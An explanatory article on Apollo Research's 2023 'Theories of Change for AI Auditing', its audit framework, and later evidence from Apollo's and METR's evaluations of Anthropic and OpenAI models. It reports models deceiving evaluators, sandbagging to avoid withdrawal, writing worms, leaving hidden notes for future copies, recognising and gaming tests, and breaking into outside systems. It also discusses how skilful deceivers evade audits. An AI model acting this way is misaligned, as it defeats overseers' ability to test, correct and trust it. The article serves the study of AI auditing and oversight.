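# Apollo Research's "Theories of Change for AI Auditing" (2023)

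## What did Apollo Research publish in 2023, and how was it received?

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* describes how audits of advanced AI systems could lower the risk of a catastrophe. Apollo, a London organisation that tests such systems for dangerous abilities and hidden aims, published it on 13 November 2023, less than six months after the organisation launched. Apollo argued that audits could change what developers of the most advanced systems decide to train and release, give safety researchers better evidence, support regulation, and show the public what the systems can do.

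A theory of change describes the steps by which an activity should produce a wanted outcome. *Theory of change*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends stating the evidence and assumptions behind each step, how confident the writer is in it, and who acts. The page also warns against combining several outcomes in one step, such as "government introduces and enforces regulation". Apollo's 2023 post follows this advice well on assumptions. It lists eight of them, along with eight limits of auditing, and treats a rule requiring audits and a rule requiring action on bad results as separate assumptions. It does less well on confidence, because it never ranks the steps by how likely they are to hold.

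### Apollo and its two documents

Apollo Research announced itself on 30 May 2023, with a team of eight led by Marius Hobbhahn. *Announcing Apollo Research* focused on deceptive alignment, in which an AI system has different aims from its developers and hides this by appearing to share them. The founders thought that many of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe involve deceptive alignment. A reliable way to detect it would also let researchers check whether a training method had worked and give lawmakers a concrete failure to examine.

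The founders planned to build evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Some would be behavioural, based only on a system's outputs and actions. Apollo would also work on interpretability, research that explains a system's behaviour from its internal workings, which the founders thought was not yet ready for use on the most advanced models. Because testing directly for deception might itself be risky, they proposed testing for its ingredients, such as whether a model has goals and whether it understands its own situation. They compared this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. Apollo meant to use these tools as an external auditor, which assesses a developer's systems or practices from outside. It had starter funding, a first-year shortfall it estimated at $1.4 million, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities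 as its fiscal sponsor. Apollo has since become a company.

One reader of the announcement, Akash, asked what would happen after a test for a dangerous ability came back positive, and thought the question was neglected. Apollo addressed this question in both documents it published that November, where it saw little point in tests unless a bad result triggers a definite action.

On 8 November 2023, Lee Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and six colleagues at Apollo published *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which maps the points where an auditor could influence how an AI system is made and released. The shorter *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* followed five days later as a post. It summarises the map and then gives an argument, mostly missing from the framework, for why acting at those points should make a catastrophe less likely. Sharkey conceived the framework and wrote the first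 draft of every section, then led the post and edited its final version. Hobbhahn contributed to every part of the post except the description of auditors' roles, and Beren Millidge, another founding member, contributed to an early draft.

### What Apollo meant by an audit

An audit is ordinarily a check against rules, as when an accountant compares a company's books with accounting standards. AI auditing is older than Apollo. The review *Auditing of AI* (2024) traces the academic literature on AI auditing to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*, and the large accountancy firms already sell AI auditing services.

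Sharkey and colleagues considered compliance checks ideal where possible, but standards for AI safety were still emerging, so in many areas an auditor would have had little to check against. They therefore used "auditing" more widely, to include evaluations and risk assessments. An audit in Apollo's sense is any assessment done to gain assurance of safety, whether of an AI system or of how a developer builds, secures, releases or governs it.

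Other writers define auditing more narrowly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines it as evaluating a system, its development and its behaviour against predetermined criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) requires a third party with deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's claims about safety and security. METR, which develops evaluations, declined the label for its early work. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots" and asked people not to regard them as auditing. The definition affects any count of successes, because a developer that lets an outside group run a few tests has been audited in Apollo's sense but perhaps not in METR's.

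### From governance to effects on the world

An auditor wants assurance about an AI system's effects on the world, but needs to find the source of a risk before the damage happens. Sharkey and colleagues therefore worked backwards from harm, asking what determines a system's effects, then what determines those factors, and so on until they reached the institutions around the developer.

The chain starts with governance, meaning the laws, norms and company structures under which people make decisions about AI. These shape how a developer trains a system, releases it, and guards it against theft and misuse. The training decisions determine the data and the "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently it is used. Learning from these inputs produces the system's mechanistic structure, the algorithms inside the trained network. That structure determines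 what the system can do and what it tends to do (its propensities). GPT-3.5, for example, usually refused to produce offensive text, but users found tricks that got round the refusals and showed that it could.

A system's behaviour also depends on its affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access. Decisions about release and security determine which affordances it gets. The system's behaviour then produces the effects that the auditor cares about.

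The unit of analysis is a system, which can include more than a model. A developer gives the model standing instructions and often a database to search. If those instructions contain the manual for a hacking tool, the system may gain an ability the model lacked on its own. A developer could therefore need a new audit even without retraining the model.

Much of this had precedents. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already distinguished two kinds of test in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) summarises. Dangerous capability evaluations assess whether a system has abilities such as designing weapons or evading oversight, and alignment evaluations assess its propensity to use its abilities for harm. Apollo adopted both, and for governance audits it drew on work by Mökander and colleagues. Its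 main addition was its emphasis on affordances. Earlier schemes had relied on the distinction between training and deployment, which Sharkey and colleagues considered a rough guide to danger because a system that learns by interacting with real people or the live internet can do harm while still in training.

### Three senses of "capability"

The framework's case for auditing affordances depends on a distinction between absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do with any possible set of affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do after using its current affordances to gain more.

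A trained chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but that capability is neither contextual nor reachable until someone loads and runs the chatbot. Sharkey and colleagues used arithmetic to illustrate the difference between contextual and reachable capabilities. They supposed that a system such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so six-digit addition is outside its contextual capabilities. If the system can browse the web, it can find a calculator and get the right sum, which makes addition a reachable capability even though the model itself is no better at arithmetic.

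With a hacking tool instead of the calculator, the same step could make a harmless system dangerous. A tester who examines a model offline and finds that it cannot carry out some attack has learned about its contextual capabilities in the test. The model may be able to reach far more capabilities after release.

Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities can also grow at different rates. A language model's absolute capabilities may increase enormously while it trains on a fixed body of text, even though it can only predict the text in that setting. A very capable system whose only contact with the world is a single terminal might manipulate the researchers who use it into granting internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large even though its contextual capabilities were small. One of the framework's main recommendations is therefore to audit every proposal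 to change a system's affordances, and to increase the amount of auditing as affordances and absolute capabilities grow.

The definition of "reachable" is hard to apply, though. It covers every affordance a system could eventually obtain, with no limit on time or the number of steps, so an auditor has to judge how far to look.

### The five kinds of audit

Apollo matched five kinds of audit to the links of the chain.

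| Audit | What auditors examine | Risk it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| System evaluation | Behaviour, capabilities, propensities and, where tools allow, internal workings | Release of a misaligned or dangerously capable system |
| Training design | Data, computation and the plan for the training run | Creation of a dangerous system in the first place |
| Deployment | Who gets access, to what, and which affordances the system receives | Excessive affordances that a developer grants on purpose |
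| Security | Defences of the system and of the organisations that handle it | Affordances that a system gains unintentionally, through theft, leaks, misuse or escape |
| Governance | Institutions that develop, regulate and audit AI | Uninformed or irresponsible decisions |

A developer might want to connect the internet to a chat assistant that until now has answered only from what it learned in training.

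Training design auditors would have started before the assistant existed. They would have checked the planned training data for dangerous material, such as text on hacking, confirmed that a slightly smaller system had been adequately audited, and asked whether the assistant would have access to the live web during training. Sharkey and colleagues conceded that removing dangerous data gives no guarantee, because a system can generalise from harmless knowledge to harmful knowledge. If the developer now retrains the assistant to browse the web better, the auditors need to check again.

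Evaluators then test the assistant in a controlled imitation of the web. They try to get it to attack a mock website, and they watch whether it does anything similar unasked. One success in any setting shows that it can carry out such an attack, but showing that it tends to do so requires a representative sample of settings, which is much harder to get.

Deployment auditors use those results to consider who should have access to the browsing assistant and on what terms. They might want trusted testers to use it before the public does, and a rule that it must get a person's permission before spending money, running code or starting new copies of itself.

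Security auditors deal with unplanned access. Hidden instructions on a web page might hijack the assistant. A thief might copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, or the assistant might copy itself elsewhere over its new connection. They also check that the developer can quickly cut the assistant off.

Governance auditors examine the company rather than the assistant. They ask who can stop the launch, whether that person has incentives to be cautious, whether staff can safely report concerns, and whether an outsider could reconstruct the decision from the records.

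Apollo expected auditing organisations to specialise and did not propose to do all of this itself. It thought cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies might be the best security auditors. The scheme is useful for finding gaps because it makes internet access, which a developer might treat as a product feature, a decision that needs review. Sharkey and colleagues put safety ahead of cost, political viability and current technical barriers. They offered a menu of options rather than a costed plan, but insisted that all of it could and should happen in practice. The options include military-grade security at developers and a regulator's prior approval for experiments with highly capable systems. The scheme leaves open who should do the auditing. Apollo took up that question in the 2023 post, which made the case for external auditors.

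### Reception

The 2023 post attracted little public discussion. By May 2026 it had 54 points and no comments on the forum LessWrong, according to the forum's list of Apollo's posts, *Apollo Research (org)*. Only three of the 23 posts on that list had fewer points, and one of those was a job advertisement. Apollo's launch announcement had 218 points and 11 comments, but launches tend to draw congratulations, so its other essays from around that time are a fairer comparison. Two of them had fairly similar scores but drew comments. Its explanation of deceptive alignment, from September 2023, had 64 points and 16 comments, and *We need a Science of Evals*, from January 2024, had 74 points and 13 comments. Forum points measure only one community's interest and would not show whether an official had read the post and used it.

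Scholars instead cite the framework, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, mostly for small points. Delaney and colleagues cite it for the observation that a model with internet access needs different, and probably stricter, evaluation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which appears to be by Apollo's own staff, uses its definition of affordances. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) cites it in passing as one of three works on auditing AI for safety, and *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists it among its references. Some papers date the framework to 2024 because a preprint appeared that January.

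Searches for the title of the 2023 post found no papers that cite it, though such searches can miss some. Barnett and Thiergart had an obvious reason to cite it in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, which is close to what Apollo had done for auditing a year earlier. They list four sources as previous work on the limits of evaluations, and the one from Apollo is Hobbhahn's *We need a Science of Evals*.

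## Do external audits change what AI developers do?

An audit reduces risk most directly by stopping a dangerous release. An evaluator finds that a system is misaligned or has a dangerous ability, and the developer withholds the system or restricts its affordances, for example by denying it internet access. Apollo Research pointed out in the 2023 post that audits need not catch every dangerous system to be worthwhile, since catching some lowers the risk. But the developer has to learn of the finding before deciding whether to release the system, and then act on it. Apollo conceded that auditors could only make recommendations, which developers were free to ignore.

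Apollo also described two possible indirect effects of audits. Audits might delay a release or the start of a training run, giving safety researchers longer to prepare for more capable systems. Apollo did not estimate how long the delay would be, and it would help only if researchers made progress during it and less careful competitors did not overtake the audited company. A developer may also be more careful from the start if it expects an audit and would lose money or reputation by failing it. Apollo thought the mere existence of auditors might make AI slightly safer.

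### The case for outside auditors

"Theories of Change for AI Auditing" (Apollo Research, 2023) gives nine arguments for external auditors, even though developers' own safety teams know the systems better. The arguments overlap a good deal and concern independence, pooled expertise, comparison between developers, and having more than one set of checks.

Apollo worried that employees who audit a colleague's model may go easy on it, because they do not want to slow everyone down or because they anticipate what their managers want. External auditors have less reason to do so, and they can also publish more about their methods and lobby for rules that a developer would oppose. Apollo admitted that an auditing company gains from more regulation whether or not the regulation is good, but thought there was so little regulation of AI that this incentive would do no harm for the foreseeable future.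 That is a convenient view for an auditor to hold, although Apollo did disclose the incentive.

"Theories of Change for AI Auditing" argues that external auditors can build broader expertise than internal teams, because competition and antitrust concerns probably confine each internal team to its own company's models. An external auditor can work with several developers, reuse the tools it builds, and lend its specialists to regulators. If auditing is profitable, the profits can pay for research.

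An auditor with several clients can also compare them and warn a company's leaders or a regulator when the company's safety culture is worse than its rivals'. Apollo hoped that sharing summaries of non-sensitive findings would calm the race between developers by showing each that the others were not rushing ahead irresponsibly. This only works if the others are in fact acting responsibly, because a summary showing that a competitor was cutting corners could make the race worse.

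An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument for overlapping checks. Suppose an internal audit and an external audit each miss 20% of dangerous systems. If their errors are independent, the external audit misses 20% of the systems that the internal audit missed, so 4% of dangerous systems get past both. If the external audit catches half of what the internal audit missed, 10% get through. If both audits miss exactly the same systems, 20% get through, the same as with one audit.

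The benefit depends on how much the auditors' mistakes differ, and separate ownership does not guarantee that they will. Two teams that use similar test scenarios or rely on the same developer documents will tend to miss the same things, and a model that can recognise a test may fool both teams.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The earliest outside tests offer little evidence either way. METR ran early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude, which it does not count as audits. It worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would inform release decisions, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

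Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 is a much better test of the direct route, because it produced explicit advice about release. Anthropic contracted with Apollo to test an early version of the model for its ability and tendency to commit sabotage. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, which describes its tests and risks.

Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. When the snapshot schemed, it was more proactive than earlier models, and it sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. It tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could deliberately underperform when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo thought that none of the sabotage attempts would have worked in practice and that the snapshot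 was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The snapshot was less capable than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy it, publicly or internally, because it deceived so often.

Anthropic said the findings largely mirrored its own observations. It attributed most of the behaviour to a known fault: the snapshot too readily obeyed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before users reach it. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and some scenarios were obviously artificial. Even so, Anthropic considered the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

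While investigating the fault, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to training. The released model very rarely obeyed such prompts. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on that version, but it inferred from its own similar scenarios that the model would now behave roughly like others already in use.

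Anthropic's actions therefore fit Apollo's theory, since an auditor warned against a version of a model and the developer released a corrected one. However, the system card does not establish that the warning caused the correction. Anthropic had already seen the problem and may never have intended to release the early snapshot. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic said that alignment evaluations had influenced Opus 4's training mainly at a high level, for example in how much it emphasised sensitivity to system prompts. Apollo's tests exposed that weakness, but the report's statement does not separate Apollo's influence from that of Anthropic's own tests. Apollo most likely added to the reasons Anthropic already had for correcting the model.

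It is harder to check whether Anthropic followed the half of the advice that concerned internal use. According to the same pilot report, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4 internally before releasing it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 coding sessions from the first week, and a researcher read the 50 or so most suspicious. It is still unclear whether employees were using the version that Apollo had warned against.

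Anthropic published the advice, which let journalists report it, as Axios did in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). METR had no such right to disclose in its early pilots.

Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI less to act on. Apollo indicated to the model that high scores might block its deployment or lead OpenAI to train the tested ability out of it. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, so it might behave differently in real use. A result like this gives a developer no clear reason to withhold a model, but only weak reassurance about releasing it.

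### METR's reviews of Anthropic

By 2026 METR was reviewing Anthropic's written arguments about risk as well as testing models. Some of these reviews coincided with changes to the documents. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 version, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. By May, METR (2026) had written an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. METR (2026) likewise reviewed a February version and then a March version of a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The order of events suggests that METR's criticism led Anthropic to improve its arguments, which is a smaller effect than a change to the models or their release.

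In an August 2026 report covering February to July, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment it knew about.

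On 20 October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They described their work as "relatively lightweight" because they had relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter their conclusions.

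Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A section heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the verdict as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. The heading is accurate, but the reassurance will stop holding as the models become more capable.

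The review appeared three months after the period it covered, so it could inform only Anthropic's later decisions. It also gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw a model. The main change that autumn was in access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, making its members embedded evaluators. Anthropic had already promised stronger outside assessment in September, so the published review cannot have prompted this change.

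The new terms gave METR more freedom to publish. Dmytro Sizov (2026), in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quoted Anthropic as saying that it could not veto METR's publications, could demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and would let METR say whether it thought a redaction was justified. Redactions still limited what METR could publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR was able to publish its highest-level conclusions and describe the important redactions.

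In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic on one significant point. METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then.

There is better evidence that facing an auditor can change what a developer does. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, employees assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this set contained a fourth incident. The company then widened its search to about 481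 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic discovered the omission because it was preparing records for METR, which did not have to detect anything itself.

### Excuses and missing cures

Apollo Research conceded that developers might use auditors as an excuse. A company could neglect its own safety work because it expects an auditor to catch any problems, and after an accident it could point to the audit to avoid liability. Apollo said only that the division of responsibility needed more thought, and offered no remedy. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran its own tests rather than leaving the work to Apollo, and found much the same problem. The October 2026 review could more easily serve as an excuse. A developer could truthfully announce that METR agreed its models were low-risk, without mentioning how little of METR's confidence came from the developer's precautions.

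Another limit is that auditors can often identify a problem without being able to fix it. Apollo hoped this would change as auditors learned more about how training produces dangerous behaviour. With Claude Opus 4, for example, Apollo could describe the deception and advise against deployment, but Anthropic, which had access to its own training process, found the missing dataset. An embedded evaluator might have a better chance. In September 2026, Apollo argued that external testers need the same access as employees because some failures arise long before a model is finished.

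### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Because there are so few leading developers, an auditing company may depend on a handful of them for most of its income. Apollo Research warned that such an auditor would be tempted to please its customers, and compared this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Developers who choose their own auditors can also favour cheap and undemanding ones. To address these problems, Apollo proposed that regulators choose the auditors.

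This would remove a developer's power to replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one, but it would not settle who pays the auditors. It also requires a regulator competent to judge auditors, and much of the expertise in the field belongs to the auditors themselves. In the cases above, the developer still chose its auditors. Anthropic contracted with Apollo in 2025, and in 2026 it selected METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

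Meanwhile, Apollo Research has relied on its own rules. In November 2025 it published norms on conflicts of interest, security, and how it communicates its science. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Apollo said this was the best way to pursue its mission of reducing extreme risks from advanced AI.

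Unlike a charity, a company can raise money from investors. This could make Apollo less dependent on any one customer, but it could also add pressure to win business from the developers it assesses. Published norms help outsiders notice conflicts of interest, but Apollo writes and enforces them itself, so they are a weaker protection than the one it proposed in 2023.

A nonprofit auditor's independence can also be questioned. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was not a meaningful check because it lacked independence, had too few staff and held only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the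 rules for accountants.

Anthropic's criteria for evaluators cover financial ties more than friendships. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A rule against holding shares would not exclude evaluators with the ties that Gyges described. The October terms, announced a month after Gyges wrote, partly address the complaint about authority because Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but METR still cannot stop a release.

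### Can developers and auditors afford it?

In its 2023 post, Apollo Research assumed that auditing would not be prohibitively expensive. It reasoned that most developers would avoid slow and costly audits unless the law required them, but that extensive audits would be worth paying for once AI was used across the economy. Systems that keep learning after release would need repeated audits, and no budget would be enough if their abilities changed too quickly between audits. Auditors would also need their own funding, including for legal disputes with developers, and Apollo called for urgent research into how to provide it.

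In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor gains from extra resources. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to perform auditing tasks, and varied each probe's size, number of queries and access to the target model. More queries and larger probes considerably improved estimates of how differently a model treats two groups of people, while access to the model's internals added little. Another task was to detect when a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. Probes given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance at this task, regardless of their size or number of queries.

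The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating lies from honest replies. With 3,000 transcripts but no view of the internal layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts but a view of one internal layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and a view of one layer, they scored 0.98. Making a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Spending more on data can therefore make up for some missing access, but in this task, seeing one layer improved scores more than having 30 times as many transcripts did.

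These results suggest that audits could be affordable if the auditor knows what kind of lie to look for. When Goyal and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of lies absent from their training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and all the data. Training on more data often made the probes worse at detecting these unfamiliar lies. The experiments also used existing transcripts and small probes, so they don't show how much it would cost to test an advanced model that works with tools for hours.

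That kind of test can be expensive. OpenAI cited work by the UK's AI Security Institute that raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text it processes). This improved the model's performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor who stops early to save money may understate how dangerous a model is.

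A developer's restrictions can hold an audit back even when computing costs do not. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. A larger budget could have paid for more researchers, but OpenAI would still have controlled which questions they could ask and which models they could test.

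## Can audits show whether a model is safe?

Apollo Research's most ambitious claim in the 2023 post is that adequate evaluations would turn alignment, making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. Without good tests, a developer might unknowingly release a misaligned system, and the first such mistake could be a catastrophe. Good tests would let the developer find the fault during training or before release, change the training and try again. Researchers could then learn from failures which methods work, as engineers usually do.

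Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, and later compared that version with the released one. The released model schemed half as often when the test instructions set no goal, but the two versions' rates did not differ significantly when the instructions strongly pushed the model towards a goal. Even the halved rate was higher than that of every Claude Sonnet model, so the retest only partly supports Anthropic's expectation that the released model would behave roughly like others already in use.

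A lower score after retraining may mean that the developer removed the tendency to scheme, or that the model learned to hide it when a test seems likely. The many-shot argument works only if evaluations can distinguish these two cases. Otherwise, each new attempt could produce a model that still tends to scheme but passes the test.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

A behavioural evaluation can show that a dangerous ability is present, but not that it is absent. If a model fails a hundred attempts at a cyberattack, the tester may just not have found the right prompt. Apollo therefore thought, in the 2023 post, that audits could support only probabilistic statements about how hard a behaviour is to elicit.

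Alignment is harder to test than capabilities. The essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* argues that behavioural tests are probably adequate for capabilities, but that judging alignment likely requires understanding the model's internal workings. A misaligned model that is trying to pass will behave as an aligned model would, so good behaviour doesn't show which kind of model is being tested. Apollo's own scheming tests also measure a model's ability to scheme together with its propensity to do so, and Apollo admits that the two are hard to separate.

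Tests also become less informative once developers optimise for them, an example of Goodhart's law. A developer that knows a test can train a model to pass it, either directly or by making small changes until the score improves. Apollo suggested keeping some tests secret from developers and using them rarely, because frequent use would itself favour models that happen to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, likewise argued that evaluators need privacy to protect their unpublished tests. Such secrecy limits how open outside auditors can be about their methods, although Apollo had counted this openness among the advantages of outside auditors.

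Even if nobody trains on a test, it will let through the models that deceive best. Suppose that developers build 1,000 models, of which 100 are misaligned, 80 of them clumsily and 20 skilfully. The test catches 90% of the clumsy deceivers and 5% of the skilful ones, and every aligned model passes. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Kind of model | Before the test | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
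| Aligned | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Clumsily misaligned | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Skilfully misaligned | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Total | 1,000 | 73 | 927 |

The test is worth running because it cuts the share of misaligned models from 10% of all models to 2.9% of those that pass. But it removes most of the clumsy models and almost none of the skilful deceivers, which are far more dangerous according to Apollo Research's *science of scheming*. Skilful deceivers therefore rise from 20% of the misaligned models to 70%, and the chance that a randomly chosen model is one barely changes, from 2% before the test to 2.05% among the models that pass.

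Retraining could make this worse. Suppose the developers retrain the 72 clumsy models that failed, and a quarter of them, 18, become skilful deceivers instead of aligned models. About 17 of those would pass a second test, nearly doubling the number of skilful deceivers that get through. The value of repeated attempts depends heavily on what fraction of retrained models become skilful deceivers, which the test cannot measure.

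### Training a model not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI studied whether scheming could be reduced by deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. They then placed models in controlled and deliberately unusual situations and looked for covert actions, such as lying or sabotage. The training significantly reduced this behaviour without eliminating it, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists its studies.

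However, the models increasingly recognised that they were being tested. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Apollo's chief executive said that some of the alignment training had at least doubled this recognition, known as evaluation awareness. It rose even though the researchers had filtered out training examples in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. When they removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning into transcripts that lacked it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

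This is good evidence that o3 behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested. But awareness cannot fully explain its behaviour, since o3 still acted covertly in 18.6% of cases with the reasoning inserted. The edits also don't show how much of the improvement after training was genuine. Hobbhahn pointed out that o3 might still recognise the test after the visible text is deleted, and the experiment would then understate the effect of awareness.

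### Evaluation awareness since the study

Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the first model that Hobbhahn saw spontaneously suspect it was being tested, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. In an experimental OpenAI model, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The later version regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it and often wrote that it remembered tasks from earlier tests.

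Making tests more realistic is slow, partly because models can be wrong about the world. Apollo once built a scenario about the successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, but the model denied that o4 could exist and responded that the next model must be GPT-5. Apollo had to change the whole scenario to make it plausible to the model.

Hobbhahn expected awareness to be the default for models trained with reinforcement learning, and thought it unlikely that a particular company had made a mistake that others could avoid. Anthropic had seen awareness increase during the training of Claude Opus 4.5 to about the level of Sonnet 4.5, even though it trained the two models differently.

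The 2026 results support his view. Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, and GPT-5.5's outputs during evaluations also included speculation that it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its public summary gives no reason, but evaluation awareness is a likely one, because Opus 4.6's outputs during evaluations included the same speculation.

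In July 2026, Apollo said it had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. This conclusion is careful, but it is only a comparison, and all the models could look safer than they are if they all recognised the tests. By September, Hobbhahn was warning the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading, as he recounts in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026).

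Reading a model's reasoning does not solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its suspicion in 0.8%.

### The technical assumptions

The many-shot argument assumes that researchers can align advanced AI by studying current systems and improving current methods. The 2025 study offers some support for this, since training reduced covert behaviour. But in *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), Apollo expected future models to be much harder to align. It thought that reinforcement learning on longer tasks might push models towards subtle deception and resource-seeking, and it left open whether training against misaligned preferences would fail.

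Some recent models also reason about their own training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects several examples, and in most of them the model's motives seem good. GLM-5.3, for instance, reasoned that dishonest shortcuts could "poison training data". Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes chose an answer it had judged to be wrong because it expected to be rewarded for matching the answer key. A model that acts with its future training in mind is harder to correct by trial and error, even if, like these models, it isn't hiding a malicious plan.

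Apollo also warned in 2023 that auditing would fail if a sudden jump in capabilities produced systems that could fool every technique at once. So far, auditors have been able to notice evaluation awareness growing, but its tenfold rise within one OpenAI training run suggests that they may not always get much warning.

Another assumption was that interpretability would progress, and in 2023 Apollo was investing in better tools. Apollo Research (2024) reported that its interpretability team had published three papers in the organisation's first year and was beginning to explore tests for deception that use a model's internals. By May 2026 Apollo described teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Evaluations had become the "second priority" of its scheming research, because tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

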